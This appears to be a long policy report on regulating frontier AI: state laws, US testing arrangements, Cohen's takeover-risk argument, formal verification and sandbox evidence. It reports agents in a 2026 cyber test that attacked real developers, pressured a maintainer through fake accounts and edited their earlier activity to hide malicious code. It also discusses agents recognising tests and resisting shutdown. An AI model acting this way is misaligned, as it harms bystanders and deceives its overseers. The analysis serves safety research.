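Laws in California and New York require developers to publish information and report accidents, but not to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Both laws focus on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models, which spares most start-ups.

California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The bill the legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version negotiated with Hochul omitted that clause.

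| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

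These laws make a company keep its promises but leave it much freedom in choosing what to promise. A developer with a demanding framework can face a penalty for a lapse that would be legal under a rival's weaker one. Disclosure still makes liability work better. A person suing over an accident can compare what the developer said it would do with what it did, and incident reports may warn other companies before anyone sues.

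### The government's testing agreements

The federal government tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 NIST, the center's parent institute, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated, also continued.

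The agreements let the center evaluate models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can measure what the model can do and not just how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says the results inform the government and lead to voluntary product improvements, but it mentions no power to delay a release.

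The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had a difficult year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now standing in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House.

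The center also stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It still sought comments in November on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using AI. The draft is also a sign that measurement methods remain unsettled, as opponents of a mandatory check maintain. But their preferred alternative depends on companies and customers learning from experience, and neither group can learn from unpublished test results.

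### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary route, focused on hacking risks. According to its text in the Federal Register, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at designing pathogens would apparently not qualify if it was only mediocre at hacking.

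A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the 30 days of access, and the two sides can jointly choose the trusted partners who get the model first. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some people in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. The Brennan Center notes that it is unclear what happens if the testers need longer or disagree with the developer about a fix. Since the order disclaims any licensing power, the developer could presumably go ahead.

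The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

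The administration completed its detailed framework in August but would not even say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The contents were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties such as which models the framework covers.

### How voluntary the review is

The order sets no penalty for developers who don't participate, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that refusing could hurt developers' chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. A voluntary scheme can include such incentives, but it is harder to reconcile with the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order.

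Fortune (2026) reported that the directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, says the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation.

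These events also qualify Lyons's praise for self-policing, which protects the public only as long as the company's judgement is sound. Lyons wrote in May, when Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public. By June the company had released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, and it and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing" and argues that even the administration does not know what a company must do to pass. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not lawfully create a licensing scheme without statutory authority. The administration did not need such a scheme to stop Fable, because it could use an existing power under export-control law.

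In June and early July, the developer of a leading model could not safely treat government review as optional. OpenAI accepted a limited launch for GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It is harder to tell whether review is still compulsory in practice. The two interventions came before the framework was complete, and the framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a company could now decline review and release its model without government intervention.

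The arguments against a mandatory check apply more strongly to this informal system than to most of the bills in Congress. A bill would at least have to name the responsible agency, and could give companies a right of appeal. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Brennan Center observes that large developers can take their case directly to the president. Start-ups probably lack that access, and without a published standard they do not know what to prepare for.

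## The case that tests cannot clear the most capable systems

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that no good enough test exists for the most capable "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer the plan expected to do most for a given goal over a long time. The article concludes that the law should forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability. Gillian Hadfield, one of the five authors, also helped devise the scheme of licensed private regulators, so the article is not an attack on outside testing in general.

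They fear that people could permanently lose control of such an agent. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic put the chance that rogue superintelligent AI destroys humanity in the double digits, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

### From incentive to ban

The central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to get more of it. Michael Cohen, the lead author, filled in the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. It runs as follows:

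1. A sufficiently advanced agent is very good at getting reward over a long period.
2. People can withhold the reward, for example by switching the agent off. The agent therefore has an incentive to stop them from interfering.
3. If the agent is capable enough to take control and has a real opportunity, it will probably do so.
4. An agent that recognises a test will behave well, because it gets into the real world only by passing.
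5. If the testers offer a real opportunity instead, the agent may take it, and the test itself causes the disaster.
6. Nobody has another way to show that such an agent is safe, so nobody should build one.

Cohen derives the incentive by assuming that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Cohen also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would be worthwhile, and that it can experiment without giving up much. If a takeover is possible, such an agent would secure its reward and then try to reduce the chance of any interruption. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent always has a use for more energy and resources. Cohen does not claim that every agent meets these assumptions, or that developers will necessarily build one that does.

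Passing a test may be weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a dangerous agent might recognise the test and behave well. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new agent would seize control if it could, and that a harmless agent always passes. If a dangerous agent would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If a dangerous agent would recognise the test and pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.9 per cent.

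Successful tests on weaker agents don't help much either. Cohen imagines researchers publishing hundreds of papers over several years showing they can trick the best agents of the day into revealing themselves. That work would become irrelevant once an agent could see through the trick, and current models already sometimes recognise tests.

A ban would need a legal definition of the agents and a stand-in for their capability, such as the amount of computing used in training or a list of dangerous skills. *Position* (2025) suggests basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own. Cohen admits that any boundary would catch some harmless systems, and he would relax the ban as the science improved. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act about as competently as the people they copy. In 2024 he described chatbots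 as imitators with rather weak reinforcement learning on top. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption would now cover fewer products.

### Where critics leave the argument

One objection to the claim about incentives, drawn from psychology, is that reinforcement makes an action more likely but need not make the learner value the reward itself. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits does not plan to seize the biscuit supply. Cohen grants that many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody knows what in human development makes them refuse. He thinks a system that searches for any way to get reward is less likely to refuse.

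This is the least certain step in the argument, because it describes an idealised agent and developers train real ones in messier ways. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on reward. An agent with almost any long-term goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, so Cohen and colleagues extend their claim to long-term planners in general.

Other researchers would avoid building long-term planners. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and values only the reward it gets before the door opens, so nothing it did to the outside world could increase that reward. Such an agent would be inconvenient for a company because it could not deal with customers or suppliers directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

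*AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) disputes the claim that tests must be uninformative. It accepts that tests will lose their value if they ignore strategic behaviour, but argues that game theory can help testers design better ones and check the reasoning in a safety case. An agent can behave differently during tests without understanding its situation. Volkswagen's cars, for example, recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Testers could make fake opportunities to misbehave so common, and so hard to tell from real ones, that misbehaving isn't worth the risk. Good behaviour would then show that the agent is deterred for now, which is useful but doesn't show that it is safe.

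The objection about competition from China applies only to the ban, which would not stop anyone in another country from building an agent. Cohen proposes restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties with them and verifying that they comply.

He complains that most academics who disagree never say which step of the argument they reject, and instead call the subject speculative or say that some other danger worries them more. Someone who thinks such agents are decades away has a reason to postpone a ban, but not to trust the tests.

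### Proof instead of trials

Two of Cohen's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed a proposal for another way to establish safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to prove mathematically that a system stays within agreed limits. Their approach has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
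- The **safety specification** states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee therefore covers every situation that the world model allows, including those no tester would think of, but nothing outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with improvised testing at level 1 and a form of automated red-teaming at level 4. They think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the range of possible situations the verifier has not covered.

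*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) adds a means of enforcement. Programs would carry a proof that they meet a specification, and computer chips would not run any program without such a proof. The paper compares this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help find gaps in them.

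Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and even a superintelligent system cannot prove something false. A regulator could therefore accept a proof from an AI system it didn't trust. This avoids the problem of an agent that behaves well only while being tested, because the checker examines only the proof.

#### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot must never exceed 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres of it. A neural network plans its route, and nobody knows how to verify the network. Engineers therefore put a short program between the network and the motors. When the sensor reports a person within 7 metres, the program slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second and keeps it there until the person has gone. The world model contains four assumptions:

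- People move at no more than 2 metres per second.
- The robot's top speed is also 2 metres per second.
- The sensor reports everyone within 7 metres, at most 0.2 seconds late.
- The brakes reduce the robot's speed by at least 1.5 metres per second every second.

In the worst case, a person walks straight towards the robot while it drives towards them at full speed. Together they close the gap by 0.8 metres before the sensor reports anything. The robot then needs one second to slow down, during which the person covers 2 metres and the robot 1.25. The gap has shrunk by 4.05 metres, so the person is still 2.95 metres away when the robot reaches its safe speed. Every other case the assumptions allow is easier, so the proof is complete.

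If someone runs at 4 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 6.45 metres, and the robot reaches its safe speed only when the runner is 55 centimetres away. On a wet floor that halves the braking, even a person walking at 2 metres per second would meet the robot before it had slowed down. The sensor cannot detect a worker who is about to step out from behind a shelf. A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second could also crush someone against a rack without violating the specification. People can be hurt in all these cases even though the mathematics is correct.

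Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given second. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds, this minimum probability is about 97 per cent. Over a year of 250 shifts, it falls below 0.1 per cent. The robot may well operate safely all year, since most errors will happen with nobody nearby, but the proof no longer gives much reason to expect it.

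Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the assumptions while the system runs and switch to a simpler backup if one of them fails. The robot can just stop, but a self-driving car on a motorway needs a backup that can steer it to safety. A developer could also deploy a system for a short period and verify it again before each renewal.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against the most worrying dangers any time soon. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had not proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

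Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to run only after receiving a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating several years of activity in a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. Even with a perfect theory, someone would have to measure the body in enough detail to start the simulation.

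He also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The manufacturer could have changed a circuit or hidden a back door, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Regulators would have to keep inspecting the hardware and software, which is work that proofs were supposed to reduce.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The warehouse model likewise sets a maximum walking speed without predicting where anyone will go. Omohundro adds, in a comment on the same post, that he never meant a DNA machine to determine which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine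 cannot make anything else.

In another comment, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the programme "vaporware" and doubts that anyone can produce cautious models that still prove something useful. In the warehouse example, the engineers might have to make the robot move very slowly all day to allow for sprinters and hidden workers, and the warehouse would stop using it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

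Omohundro's answer is a sensible way to build a DNA machine, but it works by giving the machine an easier job. The biosafety board still has to decide which sequences are safe, without a proof to rely on. For the hospital's medicine-ordering agent, engineers could try to prove that the payment system never sends an order above €5,000 or to an unlisted supplier. To prove that a ward will never run out of insulin, they would need a reliable model of illness, staff and suppliers.

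A long-term planner of the kind Cohen fears makes this problem worse, because it would search for plans that the specification permits but its designers never intended. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable system optimises against it. Proof is a good way to limit what such an agent can do through one narrow channel, but nobody is close to proving that everything it might do in the world is safe.

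### When proofs become cheap

During 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make proofs much easier to find. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proving but saw little sign that it would help with modelling the world. So far both forecasts look right. Mathematicians can state a famous problem exactly and agree on what would count as solving it, but nobody has an exact definition of a requirement such as "does not manipulate the pharmacist".

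Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans because of this progress. Dalrymple ran its programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, which had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he now expected general models to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from hackers.

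Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to examine those closely, and ARIA is paying for tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also treats Dickson's question, whether a proof describes the right machine, as an open problem. The programme began by aiming to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

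Faster proofs could still change what a regulator can reasonably demand. Verifying even the small core of an operating system once took enormous effort. If AI can do such work quickly, the regulator could require a proof for every spending cap, access control and emergency stop that a safety case relies on. Assessors would then spend less time looking for bugs in those controls and more time judging whether the limits are right.

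### Prohibit some capabilities, license the rest

ControlAI, a campaign group, would ban certain capabilities and license other advanced AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four prohibitions:

- No AI system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- A system must not be able to escape its designated environment. The regulator could also forbid access to outside networks that the developer had authorised.
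- AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a separate licence, which would be approved automatically if the application added no significant capabilities. ControlAI's American version also requires the applicant to declare the application's purpose and sector. A company that broke a prohibition could lose its licences, be forced to delete its systems and face prosecution.

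Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a third kind of licence and would have to check who their customers were. About a hundred chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that level, but they would take more than three years to train a model at the 10^25-operation threshold. Setting the licensing limit this low would make it harder to split a large training run among small data centres, but it would also cover many businesses and universities that have no plans to train frontier models.

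Like Cohen's plan, this one would have regulators act before a dangerous system exists, when they can still count chips and inspect data centres, but its prohibitions are harder to apply. There is no agreed measure of general intelligence, so a developer might not know that a model was prohibited until it had trained it. Companies already use AI to write code for AI research, so a literal ban on AI that helps to develop AI would outlaw much of that work.

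The regulator would also have to test for the forbidden capabilities, and a model that hid its abilities could appear to comply. Requiring a robust safety argument handles this problem better, because inconclusive evidence then counts against the developer. If Cohen and colleagues are right that nobody can yet produce such an argument for a capable long-term planner, this requirement alone would have the same effect as the ban they propose.

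## Does behaviour in a sandbox predict behaviour in the real world?

Engineers may be able to prove that an emergency stop works, but assessors still depend on tests for most of what an autonomous system does. Many of those tests take place in a sandbox, so they only show how the system behaves in a copy of the world. The hospital's ordering agent might keep every simulated ward stocked for a year, then order the wrong insulin in its first week of real use because a supplier had renamed a product.

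### The parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as eight parts, in symbols S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The hospital's trial would include all of them:

| Part | In the hospital's trial |
|---|---|
| U, the system under test | Version 2.3 of the ordering agent |
| E, the model of the environment | The copied stock system and the simulated suppliers |
| B, the boundary | Network rules that stop orders from reaching real suppliers |
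| C, the conditions that testers can vary | Demand, late deliveries, false messages |
| M, the monitoring | A log of each order and of what the agent had read |
| I, the means of intervention | A switch that halts a run |
| A, the preserved evidence | Saved logs, tied to the version number |
| R, the remaining risk | Whatever the trial left out, such as a supplier going bankrupt |

Breaking a sandbox down like this helps a reviewer notice gaps. For example, a complete record of the forces in a robot's gripper cannot support a claim about safe contact if the testers have lost the sensor's calibration file.

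Singh and colleagues distinguish five types of sandbox, which developers often combine. A simulation makes it easy to vary conditions, but its results can mislead if it leaves out something important. A digital twin is a model that receives live data from a real machine or site, so it can match real conditions more closely, but the connection also gives attackers a way in. Security ranges are closed networks for staging attacks, and they make a system look safer than it is if the testers assume too weak an attacker. Agent-based sandboxes let software agents use websites and tools over many steps, usually without the legal and financial consequences of real use. Regulatory sandboxes add official supervision.

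A sandbox result says something about deployment only if six assumptions hold. For the hospital, they would be:

- Fidelity: the simulated suppliers are as slow and untidy as real ones.
- Coverage: the tests included the shortages and frauds that matter.
- Observability: the log captured what the testers need to explain a failure.
- Containment: the testers knew the most harm that a run could do.
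- Transfer: there is a reason to expect the same behaviour with real suppliers.
- Governance: a named person reviews the evidence and decides what it permits.

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues grade a sandbox's evidence on 15 dimensions, including timing, resistance to attack and agreement with real-world results. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong. A claim about deployment gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on:

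L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d. Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim. Unclear evidence on any of these dimensions counts as Absent. Using the minimum grade instead of an average prevents a developer from making up for missing attack tests by running more simulations.

A grade is a judgement about evidence, not a probability that the system is safe. Even a full set of Strong grades does not prove a claim, because parts that work separately can fail together. The result also depends heavily on who chooses Rel(D), the set of relevant dimensions. A developer that persuades a reviewer to ignore timing can improve its grade without running any tests. Singh and colleagues require a stated reason for each choice and forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but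 a regulator would have to enforce these rules.

#### An agent with access to accounts

In one of the paper's examples, an agent completes most of its tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, where each tool use changes the state that later steps depend on. Someone concludes from this that the agent can safely operate real accounts.

If the testers kept complete logs and fixed the version of every task, the evidence on observability and reproducibility is Strong. But the agent never had a real account to misuse, so the tests provide no evidence that permission checks would keep it within its authority, and the evidence on containment is Absent. If the testers also left out hidden instructions and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and real consequences is Weak. The lowest grade is Absent, so the tests do not support the claim.

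Even if the developer then paid for a red-team exercise that raised the evidence on attacks to Strong, the claim would still be rated Absent, because nobody has tested the permission checks. The developer could instead narrow the claim to say that the agent completes these tasks with these sandboxed tools, which would be accurate but of little use to a customer. The hospital could fill the gap in its own evidence quite cheaply by connecting the real payment system to a dummy bank account and checking that it refuses an order for €5,001.

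#### A robot arm beside people

Another example is a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The testers run it in Isaac Lab, a simulator that can run many trials in parallel. They also use SIMPLER, a method that runs the same tasks in simulation and on real robots to check whether several control programs rank in the same order in both. The claim is that the arm can safely share a workspace with people.

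The testers can record the simulator's full state, vary the scene and run huge numbers of trials, so observability, controllability and scalability are Strong. The paired trials raise transfer to Moderate, but only for ordinary tasks. Nobody has measured how hard the real arm presses on a person, or how long it takes to react when its computer is busy, so the evidence on contact and timing is Weak. The evidence on attacks is also Weak, because the testers left out hidden triggers. Earlier simulation experiments had shown that an attacker can plant a flaw that makes such a model move wrongly when a certain object appears but perform normally otherwise.

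The claim therefore receives a grade of Weak. No number of additional simulated trials would raise the grade until the developer improves the evidence on contact, timing and attacks.

If the arm had a built-in force limiter, the safety argument would depend on the limiter, much as the warehouse robot's depended on the short program between its neural network and its motors. Reviewers could then pay less attention to how well the model sees, but only if the limiter does not rely on the same camera. The developer would have to test the limiter itself, including how quickly it acts.

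### How well results transfer

#### Robots

Robotics has some of the clearest evidence on whether test behaviour predicts real-world behaviour, because researchers can run the same control program, called a policy, in a simulator and on a real robot. They usually report the correlation between the simulated and real success rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

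Recent studies report high correlations between robot policies' performance in simulation and in the real world. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks and four policies. For soft objects, which are harder to simulate, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 on every task. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace in simulation and compared three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and the policies' ranking in simulation matched their real-world ranking on both tasks. But with only three policies, a random ranking would be correct one time in six on each task.

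*RoboWorld* (2026) is a harder test because it ranked eight policies, which have 40,320 possible orders. Its simulator is a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see after each movement. The ranking closely matched a leaderboard from real robots, and the match improved as the number and variety of trials increased. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on a high-end chip.

But a simulator can rank robots correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found the opposite, with scores slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Suppose four robots succeed in 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of simulated trials, and in 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of real ones. The correlation is 1, and a buyer who wants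 the best robot will choose correctly. But a regulator who uses the simulated scores with a pass mark of 75 per cent would approve two robots, although only one reaches that mark in real trials.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) says that the correlation between simulated and real results becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that this correlation doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. It recommends checking a simulator against paired real trials, however realistic the simulator looks.

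Not every simulator does well on such a check. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two experiments, as well as a case of low correlation. Its method uses a few real trials to correct many simulated ones, which reduced the real testing needed by over 25 per cent. This result is more useful for certification than another high correlation, because the method combines both kinds of trial and gives an estimate of the uncertainty.

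All these studies measure whether the robot completes its task, so they may miss differences in safety. For example, a robot may pack fruit equally well in the sandbox and the real world but hit a person's hand in only one of them.

#### Vehicles

Singh and colleagues apply their rule to CARLA, a simulator of city driving. A developer can control the traffic and weather precisely and replay the same scene, so the evidence is Strong on those points. It is Moderate on how well the simulated sensors and streets match real ones. It is Weak on timing if the developer has not measured timing on the car's own hardware, and Weak on agreement with real driving if the developer has not compared the two. With these gaps, good results in the simulator give only Weak support to a claim that the car is safe in a city.

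More simulated driving won't help if the scenarios leave out the dangerous event. A developer could vary the weather thousands of times without combining a hidden pedestrian with brakes that respond late.

#### Software agents

Paired trials are harder to run with software agents because websites and people change between runs, and some of the conduct testers want to measure would hurt somebody. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases.

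A sandbox test is most reliable when it shows an agent doing something dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that success at a task proves the system has at least that much ability, although it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A clean result proves much less, as with red-teaming. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model's behaviour before using the model more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs on a network were hard to test in so short a time. The institute concludes that control should depend mainly on staged release and live monitoring,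 with tests before release as one part of it.

Misconduct in simulations has counterparts in real life. Anthropic (2026) deliberately looks for such behaviour in simulated workplaces, and compares its results with a real case. After a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A regulator can't estimate from this case how often to expect such behaviour.

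### The cyber test of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To compare two such networks, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

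iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the worst run, in which a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected software developers for targets in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had spotted the danger and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, and the maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public instructions for agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

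AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases alert people, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

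In terms of the eight-part model, the boundary was too wide and the monitoring too slow. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, the last of the four days, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

### The replays

AISI's researchers replayed the worst run offline to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They stopped the record just before the agent submitted the malicious code and had its work so far summarised, which is how models usually keep track of long tasks. They then added facts to the summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses to its actions. Separately,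 the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25. The explicit ban therefore worked far better than the facts that should have made it unnecessary. The ban might have worked better in the main instructions, where developers normally put such rules.

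Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models.

Depending on the model, agents explicitly reasoned about the harm in between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use those assistants keep such files too.

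The replays are a reason not to certify an agent based on its answers to questions. If a hospital asked its ordering agent whether it would ever deceive a supplier, a perfect reply would reveal little about how the agent would behave forty steps into a difficult order.

The replays are also some evidence that a simulation can reproduce real conduct, since the model attacked in the simulator as it had on the internet. But they began when the agent was about to attack, so they show that it would go ahead but not how often it would reach that point. To learn more about that, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios and ran eight models through them. Other models made the same kind of attack. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

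In July, Mythos 5's reasoning described real people as not real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in these tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

### Testing without doing harm

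Testers can learn how an agent treats strangers only by letting it interact with real ones, who may get hurt. A closed sandbox avoids that risk but shows only how the agent treats simulated strangers.

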